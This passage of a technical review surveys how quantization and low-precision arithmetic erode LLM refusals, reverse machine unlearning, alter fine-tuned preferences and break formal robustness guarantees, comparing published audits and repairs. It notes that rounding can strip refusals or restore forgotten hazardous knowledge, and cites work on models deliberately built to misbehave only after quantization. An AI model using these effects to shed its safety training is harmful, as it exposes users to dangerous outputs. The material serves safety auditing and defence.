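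In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, the share with a unique opening rose by 40.5 points, and refusals became about 68 tokens longer. The index scales each change to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted sum, which is 0.43 for this build. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk. All ten builds in the table scored above 0.10, and 23 of the 45 quantized builds scored below it. Measurements of the models' internal activity were much worse than the index at identifying the dangerous builds.

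Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same builds that produced this result. Leaving out one build at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, but this check kept the features and cutoff fixed. With only ten dangerous builds, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Some agreement between the index and the danger labels is also expected, because the index measures changes in refusal phrases and the phrase search defined which builds were dangerous.

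The index also saves little work, because a developer still has to send harmful prompts to both the original and the build and collect the replies, which leaves only the labelling. The 51 safety tests took about 50 hours of GPU time, including the main judge's running time, or roughly an hour per build.

### Audits that favour different methods

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 quantized variants of four models, made with four PTQ methods and two kinds of quantization-aware training (QAT). No method was consistently the safest. The study's first version covered two models and found that QUIK was the safest method at 4 bits for Llama-3.1-8B but the least safe for Mistral-7B, for which AWQ was the safest.

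The choice of test mattered as well. On a multiple-choice safety test, the 4-bit builds scored higher on average than the 16-bit originals. But that test couldn't distinguish the ordinary Llama from a version whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, so it can't show that a quantized build is safe. Kharinaev and colleagues wrote 1,067 open-ended questions that did distinguish the two. Anyone planning an audit could run the same check by including a model known to be unsafe.

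The audits also disagree about whether training with rounded weights (QAT) is less safe than rounding after training (PTQ). Kharinaev and colleagues found QAT less safe, but *Q-resafe* (2025) reports more severe damage from PTQ. One likely reason is that QAT combines rounding with further training. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* notes. Two QAT builds with the same rounding could therefore differ a lot in safety because of their training text.

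*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is the most reassuring audit. It tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and a panel of six models judged the resulting responses, about 322,000 in all. In seven of the nine, the 4-bit build was no easier to attack than the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest defences before quantization. Its rate of successful attacks rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

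This conflicts with Kadadekar's results for AWQ, where refusal fell by 14 to 62 points in all five models. The models and builds differ, so both sets of results could be accurate. But the phrase search and the change of engine are reasons to doubt the size of Kadadekar's drops before doubting the other results.

Larger models may tolerate rounding better, though the evidence is thin. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantizing Llama 2 to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations raised the success rate of attacks on the 7-billion-weight model by 4.4 points on one test and 3.0 on another. The rate for the 13-billion-weight model fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points. *MOMAT* attributes the difference to spare capacity in the larger model, but the changes are small enough that a test of several hundred prompts could easily miss or exaggerate them, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

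### Sampling changes more decisions than rounding

Prasad and Pal also varied the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token, from 0 to 1.0 to test whether quantization and higher temperature compound each other's effects. For example, if quantization alone raised the rate of successful attacks by 5 points and a higher temperature alone raised it by 4, a rise of more than 9 points with both would mean that the effects compound. The effects mostly didn't compound. The index of compounding, which is positive when they do, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045.

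Temperature had a large effect on consistency. At 1.0, the measured rate of decision flips reached 53.0% in the worst case, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* found the same kind of instability without quantization. Four models each answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18–28% of the prompts, the model refused in some runs and complied in others.

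A user can ask again after a refusal, so an average over single replies can understate the risk. If a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who asks five times has about a 41% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.9⁵). An audit that uses one greedy reply per prompt would probably record a refusal for this request, both before and after quantization.

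### When only the cache is quantized

A model can refuse less often even if its weights stay at 16 bits. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* tested seven ways of approximating activations, including quantization, and found a consistent loss of safety in ten models.

While a model generates text, its key-value cache stores two lists of numbers per layer for every earlier token, a key and a value, which the model uses to draw on relevant parts of the text. In long conversations the cache can take up most of the memory, so inference engines commonly include an option to store it at lower precision.

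Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. They measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance after quantization. This measure leaves out changes from compliance to refusal, so random changes alone would produce some lost refusals. But ordinary rounding to 8 bits lost only 0.2% of refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, so random changes can't explain the large losses.

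No single bit width was safe for every model. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at 6 bits and had lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2% at 4 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Some larger models did not collapse until lower bit widths, but Qwen2.5-72B still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

Perplexity was an unreliable sign of lost refusals. Mistral-7B lost refusals at 4 bits even though its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0 at 3 bits, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Perplexity did detect Qwen2.5-7B's collapse, rising by a factor of 1,803 at 6 bits, but that model had also largely stopped following ordinary instructions, so its failure was easy to notice without measuring perplexity.

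Standard server settings can also reduce refusals. In vLLM, storing Qwen2.5-7B's cache in one FP8 format removed 30.3% of its refusals, while a more precise FP8 format removed 7.1%. The coarser format uses only two of its eight bits for the fractional part, so the only values it can store between 1 and 2 are 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75.

A quantized model can lose refusals without becoming more compliant in general. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B became worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%.

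### Why the cache can lose refusals first

Each number in a key or value belongs to a channel, and a few channels vary far more than the rest. If all channels share one step size, these few determine how large it is, as the large weight did in the first section's table. Suppose the widest channel covers a range of 15. Four bits give 15 steps, so the step size is 1. The values in a channel with a range of 0.6 then round to at most two different numbers. If that channel had its own step size, it would be 0.04.

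Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few directions in this space, while perplexity reflects all of them. If those few directions carry only a hundredth to a thousandth of the average signal per dimension, the same noise is 100 to 1,000 times as large relative to their signal. This would explain why perplexity can barely change while refusals disappear, but the argument depends on the signal being that weak.

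They test the explanation by quantizing one layer at a time to find the most sensitive one, then quantizing that layer with a shared scale and again with a separate scale for each channel. If a shared scale removes 40% of refusals and separate scales remove 10%, separate scales reduce the damage by 75%. A large reduction suggests that refusals depend on narrow channels that lost precision because outliers widened the shared scale, while a small one suggests that refusals depend on the outliers themselves, where finer scales don't help much.

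The repair follows from this measurement. Some models need a separate scale for each group of 64 channels, and others need a few layers kept at 16 bits. These are the results for the nine main models, with the share of refusals lost before and after the repair:

| Model | Cache bits | Before | Repair | After | Added cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% | 7% |
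| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | Groups of 64 | 2.7% | about 3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | 46.2% | Groups of 64 | 2.5% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 51.6% | Groups of 64 | 7.6% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% | 47% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 19.9% | Groups of 64 | 5.4% | about 3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 10.2% | Groups of 64 | 4.2% | about 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | Groups of 64 | 7.3% | about 3% |
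| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | Groups of 64 | 0.2% | about 3% |

With the wrong repair, a model can still lose most of its refusals. Quantizing in groups of 64 barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, which still lost 88.2%, and Gemma-2-9B still lost 79.2% with its first two layers kept at 16 bits. The full diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time.

Xu and colleagues say their rule picked the right kind of repair for all nine models, but the repairs in the table don't always follow the rule as stated. Under the rule, a model should get both repairs when separate scales help a lot and many layers are sensitive. Mistral-7B fits that description, with 12 of its 32 layers sensitive, yet the table lists only grouping. The measured recoveries don't depend on the rule, so a cautious developer could try both repairs and count refusals.

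### Whether quality scores can replace a safety test

A small change in perplexity does not guarantee that a model will still refuse the same requests. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with almost no change in perplexity. Kaya's half-size rounding error also changed compliance while barely affecting perplexity.

Kadadekar found that the correlation between quality and safety is positive in some models and negative in others. This doesn't show that the true relationship differs between models, because each correlation is calculated from only a handful of builds, and noise alone would usually produce mixed signs. If the signs were random, all six models would agree only about 3% of the time. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a quality score.

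A large fall in accuracy or a huge rise in perplexity means that something is broken, and the developer can discard the build before testing its refusals. Good scores aren't enough to approve a build, because refusals may depend on a small part of the model that ordinary tasks hardly use. Testing refusals directly takes about an hour of GPU time for a small model, so there is little reason to rely on quality scores instead.

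Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well before rounding and badly afterwards. Good average results from direct tests of ordinary builds therefore give no assurance about the worst case.

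## Small updates that rounding removes: unlearning and light fine-tuning

Quantization can also undo deliberate changes to a model. The best-studied case is machine unlearning, in which a developer fine-tunes a language model to behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as a copyrighted book or someone's private data. Developers do this because retraining the model without that material is usually too expensive. They keep the changes to the weights small because large ones tend to damage the rest of what the model knows.

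Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, gave the first thorough demonstration that rounding can reverse unlearning. They tested six methods on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The methods are based on gradient ascent (GA), which trains the model to predict the text it should forget less accurately, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which does the same but eases off once a passage has become unlikely. Each can be used alone or with one of two constraints that protect other knowledge. GDR continues ordinary training on material the model should keep, while KLR keeps the model's predictions on that material close to the original model's.

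GA alone destroyed the model, which then scored zero even on knowledge it should have kept. The four methods with constraints left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit rounding. These scores show how closely each model's continuation of a Harry Potter passage matched the real text, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
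|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| GA + GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA + KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model still scores low at 4 bits, so rounding doesn't make a model recite text it never learned. For GA with KLR, Zhang and colleagues report that retained knowledge rose from 13% to 89%. The 89% is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the original model's score at 4 bits. Dividing by the unrounded original's score would give 76%.

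More elaborate rounding methods didn't help. On the news articles, the score for GA with KLR rose from 14.1 to 33.8 with round-to-nearest, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ, while the original model scored 34.2 at 4 bits. On a benchmark about famous people, 4-bit rounding also raised a GA model's score from 27.6 to 49.3 on questions about the people it should have forgotten. The original model scored 76.4.

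### The step-size explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning moves the weights too little to change their rounded values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.2. By their formula, the step size (the distance between neighbouring grid values) is 0.2/8 = 0.025 at 4 bits and 0.2/128 ≈ 0.00156 at 8 bits. If unlearning raises every weight by 0.001 and the weights are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, the share that crosses a threshold is the update divided by the step size, which is 4% at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 96% of the rounded values stay the same, so the model should behave much as it did before unlearning.

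The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because rounding preserves the average update and adds noise to it. A weight that crosses a threshold moves by a whole step of 0.025, which is 25 times the original update of 0.001. Among 10,000 weights, 400 would cross, for a total change of 10, the same as the total without rounding (10,000 × 0.001). The noise has a standard deviation of √(0.001 × 0.024), or about 0.0049 per weight, nearly five times the update.

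Whether the update still works depends on how the network uses it. If all 10,000 weights push one output in the same direction, their combined noise is about 0.49, against a signal of 10. If the new behavior depends on a precise combination of a few weights, the noise overwhelms it. At 8 bits, the noise per weight is about 0.00075, which is smaller than the update. Under both accounts, unlearning should therefore survive 8 bits better than 4, so comparing the two bit widths can't show which account is right.

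The behavior clearly reverted in these experiments. At 4 bits, the NPO + KLR model scored 34.1 for reciting the news articles and 48.8 on knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 34.2 and 48.2 for the quantized original. It remains unclear whether the update was too weak at 4 bits or unlearning had left the model in a fragile state that almost any disturbance would undo.

Some evidence supports fragility. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) trains the model so that forgetting survives small changes to its weights. This consistently reduced the recovery of forgotten knowledge after quantization, although the method perturbs only about 0.1% of the parameters. A more direct test would be to add shuffled rounding errors to an unlearned 16-bit model, as Kaya did for refusals. That model would still contain the full update,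 so if the forgotten text came back, the cause would be fragility.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) instead measures the share of edited weights whose rounded value changes, and treats a higher share as a sign that more of the unlearning survives. By the argument above, that share is a poor measure of survival on its own, since an update can keep its average effect even when only 4% of the rounded values change.

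### A preference that grew or shrank at 4 bits

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured how much of an update survived rounding and what happened to the behavior. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from training data that never mentions it. They told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained two student models on 7,500 of those lists. At 16 bits, the students named the panda as their favorite animal with a probability of 53–56%, compared with about 17% for controls trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

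The net strength of the preference is the gap between the student's probability and the controls', divided by the same gap at 16 bits. At 16 bits, one student's probability was 55.8%, which was 38.5 points above the controls. Quantizing it with HQQ, a PTQ method that needs no sample text, raised its probability to 66.9%, which was 50.0 points above the controls, so its net strength was 1.30. The NF4 format cut the same student's net strength to 0.30, even though the two methods' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%.

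The fine-tuning update had not disappeared in either case. Masud and Shefa subtracted the quantized base model from the quantized student and found that the difference contained 99.8% of the original update for HQQ and 99.4% for NF4. This measure is the preserved average from the previous section, and it ignores noise. In the example with 10,000 weights, it would be 100% even though 96% of the rounded values hadn't changed.

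Masud and Shefa then rearranged HQQ's rounding errors within each group of 64 weights. They also tested students trained on text that openly praised pandas. These are the net strengths for the two training seeds of each type:

| Version | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|
| HQQ, 8 bits | 1.10, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.03 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 |
| HQQ, 4 bits, all layers | 1.33, 1.40 | 1.16, 1.19 |
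| Its errors mirrored | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.93, 1.11 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.26, 0.22 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Shuffle 3 | 1.52, 1.58 | 1.02, 0.92 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.82 |

Errors of the same size could strengthen the hidden preference by half or remove most of it, depending on which weights they affected. The controls changed by less than two points under shuffles 2 and 3, so a general change in how the models answer can't explain these effects.

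Another result is even harder to explain by a lost update. The students' training did not change the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. Rounding only that layer to 3 bits left every weight that carried the preference intact, but it still lowered the students' panda probability to 41–42%. The base model's probability barely changed.

The preference learned from panda text was much more stable. Those students needed only 9 training steps, compared with 342 for the others, so their weights had changed less. If rounding mainly removed small updates, their preference should have been the less stable one. Masud and Shefa can't say whether the difference comes from the subliminal training or from the size of the weight changes, and they tested only one harmless preference in one model. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an update can survive rounding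 almost completely on average while its effect on behavior changes severalfold.

### Merging a light fine-tune into released weights

Rounding sometimes erases a small update. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. Before release, developers usually merge the adapter into the model's weights and round the sum to the model's storage format.

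In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5 with 120 billion weights. The aim was to correct small mistakes in coding tasks, such as declaring a job finished too early, without changing how the model reasons. Even in 16-bit BF16, the median change was 1.5% of a rounding step, and only 2.6% of the weights changed by at least half a step. After merging, the remaining change was 34% as large as the trained update and pointed in a rather different direction, so only about 9% of the update survived along its original direction.

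NVIDIA also releases the model in a mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Merging the same adapter into that release produced a change only 7% as large as the update and left all the 4-bit weights unchanged.

The contrast with Masud and Shefa's 99% probably comes from where the weights start. The weights of a released model already lie exactly on the grid of its storage format, half a step from the nearest threshold. On a 4-bit grid with step 0.025, adding 0.001 to such weights changes none of them, so there are no large jumps to make up for the updates that vanish. A 16-bit model's weights are spread out between the thresholds of a 4-bit grid, and some are close enough to a threshold for a small update to move them across. Fine-tuning an already quantized model and saving it in the same format is therefore more likely to erase a small update than quantizing a fine-tuned 16-bit model for the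 first time.

Sandha and colleagues avoided the problem with a form of QAT that rounds the merged weights at every training step. They compared it with an ordinary adapter trained on the same data, and both merged BF16 models kept 34% of the update. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the original model scored 63.3%, the ordinary adapter 63.5% and the new method 69.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software, the scores were 71.1%, 70.5% and 72.3%. Since the same share of the update survived in both, the new method's advantage seems to come from training on the part that survives.

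Some of the gain may have come from copying the inference engine's 8-bit attention arithmetic during training, which the new method also did. In the release with mixed formats, the gain on Terminal-Bench was only 1.2 points. An earlier attempt at that release used one learning rate for every format, and by step 80 the rounded weights had hardly changed. The adapter kept growing, but the loss measured during training was still that of the original model.

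### Updates lost during BF16 training

The same loss can happen at every update if a developer stores the weights in BF16 during training. Near 0.17, BF16 values are about 0.001 apart, so an update of 0.00001 is rounded away, and even a hundred of them leave the weight unchanged. Developers usually prevent this by accumulating the updates in a 32-bit (FP32) copy of the weights, as QAT does with its latent weights.

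Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, found that 9 of 12 open codebases for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements have a default or documented recipe that stores trainable weights in BF16 with no FP32 copy. Four of the nine train full weight matrices. The other five train adapters, and two of these also train the part of the model that outputs the movements. At the learning rates used for the adapters, an update as large as the learning rate survives rounding, but most updates are smaller, and Singh didn't measure how many of those survive.

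Singh counted the weights that didn't change at all in every hundredth update. Without the copy, at least 79% of updates to BF16 weights vanished, and at a learning rate of 0.00001 at least 96% did. With the copy, at most 0.2% of weights in the smaller model, SmolVLA, stayed the same. Singh then tested the trained models on simulated tasks with household objects. These are the success rates, in percent:

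| Model | Learning rate | Mostly BF16, no copy | FP32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3 | 69.5 |
| SmolVLA, planning again every 10 actions | 0.0001 (default) | 88.4 | 92.6 |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 49.3 |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0 | 97.7 |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1 | 80.9 |

The training loss fell in every case, so it was of little use for detecting the problem. The largest gaps come from learning rates a tenth of the default, where even the models with the copy had not finished learning. Storing weights in BF16 also acts somewhat like lowering the learning rate, and Singh didn't test whether raising the learning rate would close the gap. Singh cites a small language model whose final loss was better with the copy at two lower learning rates but worse at the highest.

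Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for unlearning. At that rate, a run without an FP32 copy of the weights could lose most of its updates to rounding even before quantization.

### Unlearning methods meant to survive 4 bits

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, so that more weights would cross a threshold, and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. With GA and KLR, the Harry Potter score was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. But the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 46.5 to 35.5 when the model was rounded, and with GA and GDR the model could no longer answer any of a standard set of trivia questions. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

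LoRA is another way to make larger changes without disturbing the whole model. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters at learning rates of 0.0001 or more, merged them and rounded the result to 4 bits. With GA and KLR, rounding raised the Harry Potter score from 0.00 to 0.14, while the same method without LoRA scored 0.00 both before and after rounding. These experiments can't show that LoRA prevents recovery, because most of the fully fine-tuned models showed none at 4 bits. On the news articles, training the adapter with GA and KLR removed little even before rounding, leaving a score of 52.33 compared with the original model's 56.85.

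LoRA's clearer benefit is that the model retains more of the knowledge it should keep. With NPO and GDR on the Harry Potter task, the 4-bit model scored 58.10 on this knowledge with LoRA and 50.17 without it.

Margin-based methods work on the model's outputs. *QUAIL* (2026) penalizes the unlearned model's token scores for being too close to the original's, so that the weights have to move far enough to cross rounding thresholds. This makes sense whichever explanation of the failure is right, because a wider margin also leaves more room for noise.

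MASC, from Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compares the score of each token in the forgotten text with the scores of the model's most likely alternatives. It lowers the forgotten token's score only where that token still dominates, and stops training once few such places remain. Its main purpose is speed, but Di Gennaro and colleagues also tested it at 4 bits. Their comparison includes RMU, which changes the network's internal representations by pushing its activations on the unwanted material towards a random direction, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't refer back to the original model. These are the Harry Potter scores for reciting the text and for answering questions about it:

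| Model | Reciting, full precision | Reciting, 4 bits | Answering, full precision | Answering, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.70 | 94.02 | 47.12 | 38.13 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.45 | 14.00 | 30.29 | 24.41 |
| GA + GDR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.04 |
| NPO + KLR | 0.00 | 49.17 | 23.34 | 35.96 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 71.27 | 0.00 | 33.99 |
| RMU | 11.05 | 8.37 | 22.37 | 11.16 |
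| MASC | 0.90 | 0.87 | 30.90 | 25.48 |

NPO + KLR and SimNPO reproduce the original failure. With GA + GDR, the 4-bit model still can't recite the novels but can again answer questions about them, so testing recitation alone isn't enough. The retrained model is the best standard for those questions, because it answers some of them without having been trained on the novels. At 4 bits, MASC scores within about a point of the retrained model.

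MASC did less well on the news articles. Rounding raised its score for reciting them from 1.10 to 5.79 and its score for answering questions about them from 19.37 to 28.80, though both stayed below the retrained model's 4-bit scores of 20.06 and 35.35. MASC also lost much of the news knowledge it should have kept, scoring only 23.14 on it even before rounding, compared with 54.90 for the original model.

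RMU's scores fell on both tasks at 4 bits, so changing the representations may be harder to undo than lowering the probability of particular words. But the drop could partly reflect general damage from rounding, which also lowered the original model's scores. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar idea and presents its method as robust to recovery by quantization. The method pushes the representations of the unwanted knowledge away from their original state and removes the part of each update that would disturb other knowledge. At full precision, it lowered one model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.82% to 29.92%, close to guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by about a point. A developer who relies on any of these methods should test the 4-bit build on both the forgotten material and the knowledge it is meant to keep.

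## Whether robustness and formal guarantees hold for the deployed arithmetic

Testing a 4-bit build covers only the inputs tested. For small networks, a developer can sometimes prove that the model gives the same answer for every input in a region. But the proof applies to one kind of arithmetic, which may not be what the deployed model uses.

Most such proofs are about adversarial robustness. A classifier is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same label as x. Suppose x is a scan of a handwritten 9, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 1. To be robust at x, the network must still label the image 9 if an attacker changes any of the pixels by at most one level each. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this. It is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always true, and complete if it recognises every safe case.

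Most verifiers prove facts about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In single precision (32 bits), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In double precision (64 bits), the result is 1. The network that such a verifier analyzes is therefore a surrogate even for an unquantized model.

Quantization widens the gap. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) describe a tiny network that computes max(0, 2a − 3b) + max(0, a + 4b) and must never output less than 2.7. For a = 0.749 and b = 0.498, the exact output is 2.745. With six binary digits after the point and inputs rounded down to multiples of 1/64, the output falls to about 2.69, which violates the requirement. Rounding the inputs to the nearest multiple instead would give 0.75 and 0.5, and a safe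 output of 2.75, so whether the output is safe depends on the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

### Robustness at different bit widths

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that robustness can rise or fall as bits are removed, so a network that is robust at 6 bits may not be robust at 8. This happens because rounded values can land on either side of the exact value as precision increases. For example, 0.3125 becomes 0.5 when rounded to the nearest half, 0.25 to the nearest quarter, and 0.375 to the nearest eighth (a tie, rounded up). If the label changes at 0.3, rounding to the nearest quarter gives a different label from the other two.

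They measured the effect on an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, which they trained at full precision and then rounded to between 6 and 10 bits. They determined exactly whether any attack existed for each of 244 test images, allowing changes of one or two levels per pixel. The last two columns compare each quantized network with the real-valued one, image by image, and all numbers are percentages of the images:

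| Bits | Accuracy | Robust | Robust only before rounding | Robust only after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4 | 69.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full precision | 94.7 | 91.4 | – | – |

At 10 bits, the robustness rate is the same as at full precision, but the verdict proved for the real-valued network is wrong for the quantized network on 0.8% of images. The rate doesn't change because the errors in each direction cancel out. At 6 bits, the verdict is wrong on more than a quarter of images. But the counts of non-robust images seem to include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, and the 6-bit network misclassifies 26.6% of all images. If so, most of its apparent loss of robustness is ordinary loss of accuracy.

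A second experiment shows more clearly that, as with refusals, a stable average score doesn't guarantee that another property survives quantization. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and computed the largest possible difference in prediction between two students who were identical except for gender. The average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 at every bit width, but the largest difference grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6 bits.

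Later work found a clearer trend in networks made with quantization-aware training (QAT), which were generally more robust when they had more bits. In *QVIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained MNIST networks at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, all with about 97% accuracy. For one design, the network's prediction could withstand changes averaging 5 levels per pixel at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. These averages cover only the 59 and 68 images, respectively, out of 100 for which the computation finished. *QEBVerif* (2022) reports a similar pattern and suggests that it occurs because, with fewer bits, a small change to the input can more easily cause a large change in a hidden neuron. So fewer bits probably mean less robustness on average, but a developer can't infer from this whether a particular guarantee still holds.

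### Proving things about the quantized network itself

The direct solution is to give the verifier the exact integer arithmetic of the deployed network. Giacobbe and colleagues did this with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their formula is true when the pixels lie within ε of the original image, the scores are those the network computes from these pixels, and a wrong class gets the highest score. The formula represents every number as a string of bits, so it includes the same rounding and clipping as the chip. Any values the solver finds are an attack, and if it proves that none exist, the network is robust at that image.

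This method is sound and complete, but slow. The median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to nearly nine hours at 10 bits. For a larger network with 2,238 neurons, every attempt at 7 bits or more timed out after 16 hours.

In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) made the search much faster by first computing the range of values each neuron can take. For example, if a neuron's input is always negative, its output after a ReLU is always zero, and the solver can ignore the other cases. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters, the median time for the images each method solved fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. When each pixel could change by up to four levels, the new method solved 54 of 97 images and the old one solved one.

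QVIP replaces the logical formula with integer linear programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A rounded neuron's output changes in steps, so QVIP gives each step a yes/no variable and links these variables to the neuron's input with inequalities. On one of Henzinger and colleagues' networks, it solved all 97 images in the same test. But on a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, it solved only 12 of 49, even with two hours per image and 28 processor threads.

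Sena and colleagues instead check the program that implements the network, using tools designed for ordinary software. Their method handles fixed-point and floating-point code and can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour.

These networks are tiny. The Llama model in the first section has about 150,000 times as many parameters as Henzinger and colleagues' network, so none of these exact methods can verify anything about a quantized language model.

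Part of the difficulty of verifying quantized networks may be fundamental. Verifying a real-valued ReLU network is NP-complete, so finding an attack can be very hard, but checking a proposed one is quick. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network can be PSPACE-hard, which researchers generally believe is harder. However, their proof needs numbers whose bit width grows exponentially, and it lets properties be stated in a richer language than robustness requires. Anyone can still check a proposed attack on an 8-bit network quickly by running the network, so the theorem doesn't show that verifying 8-bit networks is harder in this sense. A more practical obstacle is that the linear programming methods that make real-valued verification fast don't work on the steps that rounding creates.

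### Training an integer network to be certifiable

A developer can also train the network so that a simple proof of robustness is enough. Interval bound propagation replaces each input with a range and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 3a − 2b, divides the result by 4 and rounds down. If a lies between 2 and 4 and b between 1 and 3, then 3a − 2b lies between 0 and 10, and the output lies between 0 and 2. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding the two ends gives the output range. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the input ranges can succeed.

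In ordinary networks, the ranges usually grow too wide to prove much. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains an 8-bit network directly on these ranges. The loss penalises any overlap between the right class's range and the others, and the straight-through estimator (STE) carries the gradient through the rounding. If overlap remains after training, the verifier searches for an attack. If it finds none, it splits the input range in two and tries each half. This process always ends because an integer network has finitely many inputs.

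These are the accuracies without an attack and the shares of images that are both correct and certified, in percent:

| Data | Method | No attack | Changes up to 1 level | Changes up to 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1 | 99 | 53 |
| MNIST | Lechner and colleagues | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Henzinger and colleagues | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
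| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Lechner and colleagues | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

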